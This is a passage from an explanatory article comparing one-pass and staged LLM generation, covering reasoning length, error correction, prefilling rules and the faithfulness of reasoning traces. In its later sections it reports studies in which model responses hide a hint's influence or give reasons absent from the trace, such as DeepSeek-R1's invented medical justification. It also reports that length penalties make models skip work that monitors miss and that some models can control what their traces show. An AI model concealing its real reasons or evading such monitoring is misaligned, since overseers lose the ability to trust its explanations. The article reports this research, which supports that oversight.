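Writing one section after another improved breadth and depth but made the text slightly less coherent and clear, with occasional repetition. Quality fell much further when the model wrote all the sections at the same time, because it wrote each one without access to the others.

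Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 of AgentWrite's texts to the training data of a nine-billion-parameter model, which allowed it to write more than 10,000 words in a single output. The 2,000-word ceiling therefore came from how developers had trained their models and was not inevitable in one-pass generation.

A successor, *LongWriter-Zero* by Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to reward a model for good writing, suitable length and correct format. One version planned at length before writing, in the same output, and the other wrote directly. The planning version did worse early in training but ended with better control over length and an Elo rating of about 1,200, against 700 for the other. A gap of 500 points normally corresponds to winning about 95% of direct comparisons. The judge was from the same family of models as the writer and the reward model for writing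 quality, so it may have shared their biases. Even so, extensive reasoning doesn't have to shorten the response if training rewards a suitable length.

### Whether longer is better

Model judges tend to favour longer texts, and Sun and colleagues did not control for length. Mixtral wrote four kinds of summary in their experiment, and the longer the kind, the more comparisons it won. GPT-4's summaries won 34, 53 and 77 comparisons as their average length rose from 126 to 146 to 174. Some of the advantage of three calls may therefore come from length alone, although the scores for missing information suggest that some of the extra text was useful.

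Other experiments suggest that the content of the intermediate step affects length more than the number of calls does. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested several methods with GPT-4.1 on eight sets of documents.

| Method | Calls | Summary length as a share of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | One | 28.9% |
| Chain of thought | One | 37.9% |
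| Extract key sentences, then summarise | Two | 23.5% |
| Write a plan, then summarise | Two | 40.4% |

The one-pass chain of thought produced longer summaries than the plain prompt, although their measured length would be too high if it included any of the reasoning. The two-call methods produced both the shortest and the longest summaries in the table. Extracting sentences first limits what the summary can draw on, while writing a plan first can give the model more to cover.

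Two PhD students then rated some of the summaries from 1 to 5. GPT-5, which reasons internally before it writes, scored highest for completeness (4.48) but lowest for conciseness (3.17). The method that extracted sentences first scored lowest for completeness (2.77) and highest for conciseness (4.42). GPT-5 and the plain GPT-4.1 summaries both averaged 4.02 across completeness, conciseness and faithfulness to the source, so the greater detail was useful only to readers who valued completeness over brevity.

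A model judge gave every method between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness to the source, while the students' averages ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. A developer who uses such a judge may not notice when the extra detail is wrong.

A fair comparison of one-pass and staged generation would set the same target length for both and count the required facts in each response. For the careers chatbot, a developer could count the replies that address both the gap in the CV and the applicant's sleeplessness. If the one-pass replies leave something out, it makes sense to first ask for a fuller assessment in the same prompt, since this avoids another call.

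### Shortening the reasoning on purpose

Some developers want shorter reasoning because it costs less and reduces waiting time. In *Chain of Draft* by Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), the prompt instructs the model to think step by step, using at most five words per step, and includes worked examples in this style. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. An ordinary chain of thought explains the subtraction in six numbered steps, while the short version contains only the equation 20 − x = 12 and its solution, 8.

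The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of output tokens. The word problems come from GSM8K, and the sports task is to judge whether a sentence is plausible.

| Task and model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary steps | Accuracy, short steps | Tokens, ordinary steps | Tokens, short steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, GPT-4o | 53.3 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 205 | 44 |
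| Word problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 190 | 40 |
| Sports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.6 | 93.2 | 97.3 | 189 | 14 |
| Word problems without examples, GPT-4o | 56.9 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 278 | 76 |
| Word problems without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.9 | 90.4 | 65.5 | 249 | 74 |

With worked examples, short steps kept most of the benefit of reasoning on word problems and did better than ordinary steps on the sports task. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly all of the benefit. Short steps still helped models with three billion parameters or fewer, but these models lost much more accuracy than the larger ones.

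Xu and colleagues say that the method maintains transparency, but they measured only accuracy, tokens and time. In the lollipop problem, the claim is reasonable because the equation contains the whole calculation and is easy to check. In other tasks, a five-word step could leave out information a reader needs. For example, the careers chatbot might write only "anxious; reassure first", without its evidence for the anxiety. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether changing a short step changes the answer.

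Training can also shorten the reasoning. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models on 1,000 problems, keeping only as much reasoning as a simpler model needed to find the answer. This reduced the number of tokens used on most of the paper's mathematical benchmarks by 24% to 66%, usually with little loss of accuracy. In about a third of the training examples, the simpler model solved the problem without help, so a short note such as "Direct answer" replaced the reasoning. A model that learns to do this provides no reasoning to inspect on problems that are easy for it.

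Developers can also use a length penalty, which reduces the reward for long outputs during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists such penalties among the reasons why reasoning may become harder to monitor. A model trained to be brief may leave out information that a reviewer needs.

Luc Feron and a co-author (2026), in *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, tested this on small models. They trained the models on mathematics problems with this reward:

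R = a × (1 − α · S(z))

Here, a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. z is the number of standard deviations by which the output's length exceeds the average for correct outputs to the same problem, and S converts z to a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a correct output receives 0.80 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer.

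The researchers then ran the hint test on exam questions. As the penalty increased, the reasoning more often acknowledged relying on hints that had changed the answer. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had reported the opposite, but it identified acknowledgments by searching for keywords such as "professor". Feron and the co-author roughly reproduced its results with a keyword search, then had a model judge whether the reasoning said that the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, the earlier paper's models also acknowledged hints more often as the penalty increased.

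Some of the increase could have occurred because shorter reasoning was already more likely to acknowledge the hint. But under the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for length. They have no convincing explanation for it.

The penalty also led the models to skip work. One model had to count spelling mistakes in a long text that contained a single misspelling. Before training, it checked every word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards, it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%.

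In a programming task, a model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. After training with a length penalty, it often left out the later parts of the code that needed no changes. A model judge that read the reasoning could not detect these omissions, because the reasoning did not mention them. A developer who trains with such a penalty therefore needs to check that the response itself is complete, even if hint tests show good disclosure.

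These shortcuts didn't noticeably carry over to ordinary conversation. A model judge compared answers to 100 real user requests by two models, one trained with the penalty and one without. It found that both models had similar rates of false claims, confused reasoning, and answers with too much or too little information.

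## Correcting a wrong intermediate step

A wrong step in the reasoning that nobody catches can harm the response equally in either design. Suppose the careers chatbot reads about the two-year gap and wrongly writes in its reasoning that the applicant was dismissed from their last job. In one-pass generation, the model continues from text that includes this sentence, so the reply may explain how to discuss a dismissal. In staged generation, the software copies the sentence into the second prompt, probably with the same result.

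Producing the reasoning and the response in separate stages allows an outside correction before the response begins. Wang and colleagues considered such a correction infeasible in one pass. The benefit depends partly on how often the model would have corrected the error by itself.

### How one error leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities.

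Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for instance, said that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a new conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of the false claims from its own wrong answers as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87.0%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model makes an early mistake and then makes further false claims that fit it, including claims it would reject in isolation. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the right verdict was always "no", and a model that leaned towards "no" would have scored well.

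In these tests the early mistake was the answer itself. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions to test what happens when the reasoning comes first. The models then made no errors on the senator questions and answered at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions incorrectly. But about 95% of the outputs with wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and then chose the one that didn't exist. In a separate conversation, it wrote that there was no such flight.

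*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this pattern to false statements in the context, which strengthen the model's association with related false continuations. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, sampling more randomly did not help, and GPT-4 acknowledged a mistake and revised its answer in only a few cases.

### Whether models notice their own mistakes

Early attempts to have models review their own reasoning had poor results. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse after a review.

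Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models struggle to correct their reasoning because they generally have trouble locating even clear-cut errors. When the researchers told them where the error was, their results improved on all five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, even with a correct solution for comparison. A reviewer who can point to the wrong step is therefore likely to help more than a general instruction to check the reasoning.

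A model can also fail to correct an error that it is able to recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. In the simplest example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals, and the inserted answer was 3. When the error was in the user's message, the model objected and answered 2, but when it was at the start of the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without adding anything.

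Tsui calls the gap between these conditions a blind spot and defines it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

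| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Word problems with an inserted error | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics with an error from a real model's solution | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so these models were often able to correct the error but did not. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

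In staged generation, the model may therefore correct an error that it would have accepted in its own unfinished turn, provided the second call presents the reasoning in a user message. Tsui suggests that systems that feed one model's output to another may benefit in the same way. But telling the model to base its reply on the reasoning could discourage it from objecting.

The benefit is also likely to be smaller for errors that models make naturally. Tsui collected mathematical and factual errors that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented these errors to the models in a user message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

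These rates are far below the 67% and 87% that Zhang and colleagues found. Tsui's models were smaller, and their task was harder because they had to notice an error and arrive at the correct answer, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 only had to judge one specific claim, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677.

Training appears to explain much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning-model output were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, although few of them involved mathematics.

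Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. After an error in its own turn, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 90.8%, averaged over the three sets of questions. Adding "Wait" raised V3's figure to 90.2%. The objection that one-pass generation can't recover from a wrong step is therefore much weaker for reasoning models.

### Checking claims in separate contexts

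Models judge single claims better than long texts, and developers can use this to correct errors. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model draft a response, write questions to check its facts, answer those questions and then write a corrected response. The draft, questions and answers are the intermediate text.

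In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. It then correctly answered "Chicago" to the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and left her out of the final list.

The researchers varied how the model answered its questions. In the joint version, it wrote the questions and answers in one output, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answered the questions from a second prompt that contained only the questions. In the factored version, it answered each question from a separate prompt, which contained neither the draft nor the other answers. The "factor and revise" version added calls that compared each answer with the draft.

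The table gives results for Llama 65B. The two list tasks are scored by the percentage of listed items that were correct, the third task by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last by the percentage of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support.

| Method | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17 | 12 | 39 | 55.9 |
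| Joint | 29 | 15 | 46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 48 | 63.7 |
| Factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Checking in the joint version helped on every task, so a check can be useful without a separate context. Hiding the draft helped further on every task, though only slightly on the questions with several answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this further improvement to the model's tendency to repeat false claims in its context.

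The largest gain for biographies came from the explicit comparison. The joint version had no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of this gain required separate calls.

The corrected responses were also shorter. Based on the averages for biographies, the model wrote roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts without a check, and 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported facts with "factor and revise". For most purposes, this is an improvement. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but also correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of over a third that would matter to someone who needs a complete list.

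The wording of the questions also mattered. With separate prompts on the Wikipedia categories, precision was 22% for open questions and 19% for yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. For the careers chatbot, a developer should therefore ask "What does the message say about why the applicant left their last job?" rather than "Was the applicant dismissed?" This call needs the applicant's message but not the chatbot's mistaken reasoning.

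Separate contexts can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On the birthplace lists, Llama answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, and its wrong answers could confirm an error or remove a correct name. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data the method may confirm wrong answers, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. A search engine, a database or a person who knows the facts can help.

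### Editing an output and continuing from it

The claim that nobody can modify a step in one-pass generation is true for someone who receives only the finished output. The applicant can reply "I wasn't dismissed" and get a new response, but can't change the reasoning behind the first one. A developer with suitable access can do so in four steps:

1. Stop the output when the reasoning ends, or let it finish and discard the response.
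2. Find the first wrong step and delete everything after it, because the model wrote the later text with the error in view.
3. Correct the step, or delete it so that the model writes it again.
4. Send the original prompt with the remaining text as the start of the model's own turn, and let the model continue.

Suppose the careers chatbot's reasoning contains these steps:

1. The applicant has an interview at nine tomorrow.
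2. The applicant was dismissed from their last job.
3. The reply should explain how to discuss the dismissal.

The developer keeps the first step, changes the second to "The applicant has a two-year gap on their CV and does not give the reason", and deletes the third. The model then writes a new third step and a response. If the developer kept the old third step, the response might still discuss a dismissal.

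Regenerating the wrong step is easier to automate because nobody has to write the correction, but the model may repeat the mistake. Both methods amount to staged generation, but the corrected text stays in the model's turn, so the rest of the prompt doesn't have to change.

Correcting a wrong step is easier when software can identify where each step begins and ends. With the function-like traces that Cohen and Cohen used, a user can prompt the model to complete a partial trace. More than 99% of the steps were well formed, so a program could nearly always separate them.

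Cohen and Cohen also distinguish local errors, which occur in a particular step, from non-local errors, where every step seems correct but the final answer is wrong. Most wrong answers in their analysis involved a local error. Non-local errors happen when the model has inferred the wrong procedure from its examples. Editing a single step won't fix them, since the model needs a different plan.

### Which providers allow it

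Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit its output and have it continue from the edited text, because their own software assembles the model's input. Companies that offer models over the internet have different rules.

DeepSeek allows the procedure for its reasoning models. Its *Chat Completions API* returns the reasoning as readable text, and a beta feature lets a developer supply reasoning for the model's last turn. To do the same with ordinary output, the developer puts the opening text in a final message with the role "assistant" and sets "prefix" to true, as DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* explains. LiteLLM is a library for calling many companies' models, and its *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Mistral as accepting such text too.

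Readable reasoning is more widely available than editable reasoning. Google Cloud returns the reasoning of some DeepSeek and Kimi models as text, but developers may not be able to send back an edited version. Tsui tested mostly open models because most closed ones did not continue from supplied text.

Anthropic has become more restrictive about prefilling, which means supplying the first words of Claude's reply. Its 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling, but Anthropic supported it only when the model's extended thinking was off. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling at all. Anthropic states that a prefilled request returns an error if the model doesn't support it.

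Developers can't edit Claude's thinking traces either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company returns them encrypted. In a longer conversation, the developer sends these blocks back with each new message. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, sending a block back now causes an error if the developer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before it. On four other recent models, this rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

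A developer who needs to change earlier messages can have the affected reasoning blocks removed, but the model then continues without them. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning and using it to train their own models without permission. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves out the text of its thinking unless the developer requests a summary. Editing that summary would not change the trace the model uses.

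Staged generation is still possible under these restrictions. A developer can ask Claude for a written assessment of the applicant as an ordinary response, correct it, and put it in the user message of a new conversation. However, Claude may reason again in the second call, and nobody can edit that reasoning.

### Correction by people

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) tested what people do when they can see and edit each stage. They recruited 20 employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning experts. Each participant did one of two tasks twice, once with a chain of prompts and once with a single text box. Both interfaces used the same version of LaMDA. Half the participants started with the chain and half with the text box.

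One task was to rewrite blunt feedback on a presentation as a friendly paragraph with suggestions. The first stage of the chain listed the problems, such as too much text on the slides. The second suggested improvements for each problem, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. The other task was to make English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris.

Participants rated the interfaces from 1 to 7. For control, the chain scored 6.2 and the text box 4.5. For helping participants think through the task, the chain scored 6.0 and the text box 3.6. The chain scored 5.4 for transparency, significantly higher than the text box. Two people who didn't know which interface had produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time.

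When people using the chain changed text after seeing an output, they refined what the model had written 77% of the time, compared with 41% in the text box, where they more often undid the output or wrote their own text. With the chain, they were also less likely to rerun the model without changing anything (36% of cases, compared with 51%). Some removed irrelevant topics from the flashcard list before the next stage wrote sentences about them. Others ran individual stages to find the source of a problem in the final result, which Wu and colleagues compare to unit tests in programming.

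This is good evidence that editable stages help people steer a model, but weaker evidence that they help people correct errors. The study didn't count how many wrong steps participants found, or how many correct ones they spoiled. The researchers also designed the chains in advance, so some of the benefit may have come from a good division of the task. With the text box, participants could edit the output too, and the model didn't have to write its reasoning before the response, so the study didn't compare one-pass reasoning with the same reasoning in stages.

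The transparency rating measures whether people felt that the system showed how it reached its result, not whether the reasoning was faithful. Nine participants said that the chains were more complex and harder to learn, and four were unsure how changing one stage would affect the final result. Their uncertainty is understandable, since the readers Levy and colleagues tested were bad at judging which sentences had influenced later ones.

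### How much a check can help

Suppose a response needs three steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. If a check after each step repairs half the errors, each step is right 95% of the time, and the chance that all three are right rises to 85.7%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the check never changes a correct step into a wrong one, and that the response needs every step. The second assumption is the riskiest, as the results by Huang and colleagues suggest. Let p be the chance that a step is right, g the share of errors that the check repairs, f the share of correct steps that it spoils, and n the number of steps. Then:

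chance that all steps are right = (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to three steps that are each right 90% of the time before the check.

| Errors repaired | Correct steps spoiled | All three steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 72.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 74.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 63.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 75.4% |

A check that repairs half of the errors but spoils 5% of the correct steps barely helps. It does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 5.6% of the correct steps, because there are nine times as many correct steps as errors. The last row shows the expected outcome for a check that repairs about as many errors as the best result in Tsui's test of small models on their own mistakes.

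Errors are often not independent. If they tend to occur in the same difficult conversations, more than 72.9% of the outputs will be free of errors. In the extreme case, where the model gets either every step right or every step wrong, the figure is 90%. Snowballing is one reason errors may occur together. It also makes a check after the first step especially valuable, because correcting that step can prevent later errors.

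A check by the same model may also miss the errors that matter most. If the model has learned a wrong date, it may give the same date when asked about it separately. The repair rate for such errors could be close to zero, even if the check finds many careless mistakes.

A wrong step doesn't always spoil the response. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 often gave the right word after decoding some letters incorrectly, and Zhang and colleagues sometimes saw a correct answer follow invalid reasoning. If 30% of the outputs with a wrong step ended in a good response, 81.0% of all responses would be good without any check (the 72.9% with no wrong step, plus 30% of the other 27.1%). The careers chatbot might mistakenly call the applicant calm but give excellent advice about the CV. Correcting that step would make the reasoning more accurate without necessarily improving the reply.

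Developers can estimate these rates before adding a check to their system by labeling the steps in a sample of outputs as right or wrong, running the check on all of them, and counting the errors it repairs and the correct steps it spoils. They should use errors that the model made itself, since inserted errors may be much easier to correct. They should also compare the final responses with and without the check, because some repaired steps may not have affected the response.

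## Models trained to reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought, or thinking trace, and then its response in one pass, with a marker between them. Software can use the marker to separate the two, which allows a company to hide the trace. Some models also accept a separate limit on the trace's length.

### Limits on length

In a one-pass prompt, a word limit for the reply may also shorten the reasoning. A separate limit for the reasoning avoids this. An example in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* allows 16,000 tokens for the whole output and up to 10,000 of those for thinking, which leaves at least 6,000 for the response. Google Cloud offers a similar thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, and a choice of thinking levels for Gemini 3.

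Anthropic has since dropped the separate budget. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests that include one. Developers can lower an effort setting instead, but this reduces the whole output, so shortening the trace may also shorten the reply.

The overall token limit still covers both the reasoning and the response. OpenAI warns that a model can reach it before writing any visible text, in which case the developer pays for the reasoning and receives no response. Its models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. For initial experiments, OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for both.

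### What developers and users can see

DeepSeek returns its models' traces as readable text, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw trace, and its recent models return no thinking text unless the developer requests a summary. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request. Google offers optional summaries of Gemini's thoughts, but some thoughts, such as images, may have no text summary, according to its Japanese guide *Gemini の思考*. People who use an app built on these models see only what its developer chooses to display, which may be just the response.

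Companies hide reasoning traces partly to stop competitors from training on them. Davies and Bearman add that a trace may contain dangerous information that the response leaves out. Some outside evaluators get access. For example, the developers in a pilot assessment by the evaluation group METR shared raw traces under agreed terms.

A summary of a reasoning trace is a separate text from the trace itself. Anthropic has a different model write the summaries of Claude's reasoning and says that they preserve the key ideas. But any summary can omit a doubt, an abandoned approach or the influence of a hint, and can make the trace seem easier to follow than it is. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow it.

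Readers may mistake a summary for the reasoning itself, especially when it is written in the first person. In OpenAI's example, the summary for a question about the capital of France includes the words "I'm looking at a straightforward question".

Summaries also make hint tests harder to interpret. Suppose traces disclose a hint in 60% of the cases where it changed the answer, and summaries preserve 80% of those disclosures. The disclosure rate measured from the summaries would be 48% (0.6 × 0.8). It would also be 48% if the traces disclosed the hint in 48% of those cases and the summaries preserved every disclosure. A developer who sees only summaries can't tell these situations apart, and can't run the tests that cut off or alter the reasoning.

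A developer might try to avoid the problem by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the response, but Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning. Asking the careers chatbot to assess the applicant is different, because the request concerns the applicant and not the model's thinking. The assessment would still be part of the response, however, and the trace behind it would stay hidden.

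### Influences that appear only in the trace

The hint tests described earlier mostly examined the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used the data from *Lie to Me*, the earlier test of 12 open-weight models, to check whether the response disclosed the hints' influence. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question appeared with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without permission.

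In 10,506 of about 35,000 outputs, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the trace and the response separately for keywords linked to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and response | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Response only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

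The trace mentioned the hint in 98.6% of cases where the response did, and in 82.5% of cases where the response did not. Readers can therefore infer from a mention in the response that the trace probably contains one too, but they can infer little about the trace if the response leaves the hint out.

The share of cases where only the trace mentioned the hint varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned one in its response.

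Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the trace and the response in 58.8% of cases. They mentioned the answer-key hint only in the trace in 62.7% of cases, and hints about their own previous answer only in the trace in 72.2%. A low trace-only rate doesn't always mean that the response disclosed the hint, since the trace may omit it too. For hints based on a visual pattern, the trace-only rate was 40.9%, but in about another 38% of cases neither text mentioned the pattern.

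Young also read more than 60 outputs to see how the responses left the hint out. In the models with high rates, the most common pattern was a response containing only the answer's letter. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's trace mentioned the unauthorised answer key and ended with a decision to answer B, and the response was simply "B". Such a response leaves out the model's reasons without giving false ones.

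Other responses were more misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained medical reasons for option B, but the model answered with the hinted option, D. It justified D by claiming that diabetic patients have more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter, but this explanation did not appear in the trace. Someone who read only the response would think that the model had chosen D for medical reasons.

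The 55.4% figure probably overestimates how often a response conceals an influence that the trace admits. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily occur by chance in a trace thousands of tokens long but are less likely to occur in a short response. Young describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases, but this doesn't address accidental matches. The models might also have given some of the wrong answers even without a hint. In about 6.5% of cases the output reached its length limit, which Young estimates could have added up to 3 percentage points to the overall figure.

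Even so, the individual examples show that a response can omit or replace the reasons in its trace. Young suggests that training may be the cause. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, the reward does not depend on whether the response reports the reasoning in the trace. The study did not test this hypothesis.

### Responses that depart from the trace

Keywords can show that a response omits something, but not whether the answer depends on the trace. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) altered traces to test whether their steps affect the conclusion they reach, and whether the response follows that conclusion. The tests used six open-weight models, 198 questions from GPQA and 88 simpler factual questions from MMLU.

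To test the first connection, the researchers inserted a false restatement of the answer options near the beginning, middle or end of a trace. One version shifted the labels, so that option A became B, B became C and so on. Another misstated the option the model had chosen. The model then continued the trace.

A model passed if it pointed out the error and kept its original conclusion, or if it accepted the false step and changed its conclusion to match. It failed if it accepted the new labels but still chose the old letter, because a step that should have affected its conclusion had not.

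Average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA and from 49% to 68% on MMLU. Models usually passed more often when the false step looked like a reconsideration of earlier reasoning than when it continued that reasoning. For the relabelled options on GPQA, QwQ-32B's pass rate was 69% with an apparent reconsideration and 40% with a continuation. A reader who finds a mistake in a trace therefore can't assume it affected the conclusion.

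For the second connection, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the trace. The new conclusion either stated that a different answer was correct or gave a plausible argument for that answer, written by GPT-4o mini. The model then had to answer immediately or write a normal response, which could include an explanation before the final answer.

The table shows results in per cent for three models, all built on Qwen2.5-32B. Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning. The last two columns average the immediate and normal answers.

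| Model | Same answer both ways, GPQA | Same answer both ways, MMLU | Answer matches altered conclusion, GPQA | Answer matches altered conclusion, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 67.1 | 94.5 | 40.8 | 81.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 66.8 | 78.1 | 29.9 | 49.6 |
| QwQ | 83.8 | 85.6 | 19.5 | 13.4 |

On GPQA, the first two models gave a different answer about a third of the time depending on whether they could write an explanation first, so some of their reasoning took place in the response. In one example, QwQ's trace ended by choosing 39% as the answer to a question about people in Tunisia. QwQ gave that answer when it had to respond immediately, but when it could explain first, it chose 24%, citing a survey and saying that 39% or more would be inconsistent with the data.

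The low figures in the last two columns are harder to interpret because most of each trace still supported the original answer. A model that rejected the altered conclusion may have been following the rest of its reasoning. If a trace argues for option B over several pages and then ends with "the correct answer is C", answering B would be sensible but would count against the model. QwQ usually gave the same answer with or without an explanation, yet that answer rarely matched the altered conclusion, so its explanations were not the main reason for the mismatch.

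Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the trace's conclusion can improve accuracy, but they care more about whether people can use the trace to predict and control the answer. Their result suggests that a developer who changes only the last line of a trace will often fail to change the response. But their figures come from altered traces, so they don't measure how often an ordinary response contradicts its trace.

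### Reading the response alone

Someone who reads only the response can check its facts and argument, but can't safely infer why the model reached that answer.

For users who can't see the trace, a reasoning model's output is about as transparent as a direct answer, even after thousands of words of reasoning. A developer who wants to rely on the explanations in responses should run the hint test on the responses themselves, because good results for the traces may not carry over.

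Seeing the trace would help, but companies' own tests show that traces aren't fully reliable either. Davies and Bearman reviewed the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful thinking in its tests, though its more powerful models do better. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but describes the new model's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

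These reports can't be used to rank the three companies, because each measures faithfulness or legibility differently. None of the companies publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests without access to the raw traces. Some newer models are better at controlling what they write in their traces, which could make monitoring less reliable.

Staged generation gives a developer an intermediate text to read, but with a reasoning model, each call also produces its own trace:

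c → t₁ → s → t₂ → r

The first and second calls produce the reasoning traces t₁ and t₂. The first call's response, s, is the careers chatbot's assessment of the applicant. Like any response, s can omit something that t₁ contains. The final reply can also depend on new reasoning in t₂. A developer can read and correct s, but s is not a full record of how the system reached its reply.

### Whether separate stages still help

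Built-in reasoning provides some of the benefits that developers once sought from separate stages. Anthropic says thinking lets Claude check intermediate results and abandon approaches that don't work. Reasoning models also corrected most of the errors Tsui inserted into their output. OpenAI advises developers to give reasoning models a clear goal and firm constraints without prescribing every intermediate step. This advice suggests that a detailed stepwise prompt may no longer be the best way to get reasoning and a response in one pass, but it is not an experimental result.

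*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the test in which models could decline to answer, also examined whether reasoning models still benefit from separate calls. If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one costs b points, the final score is:

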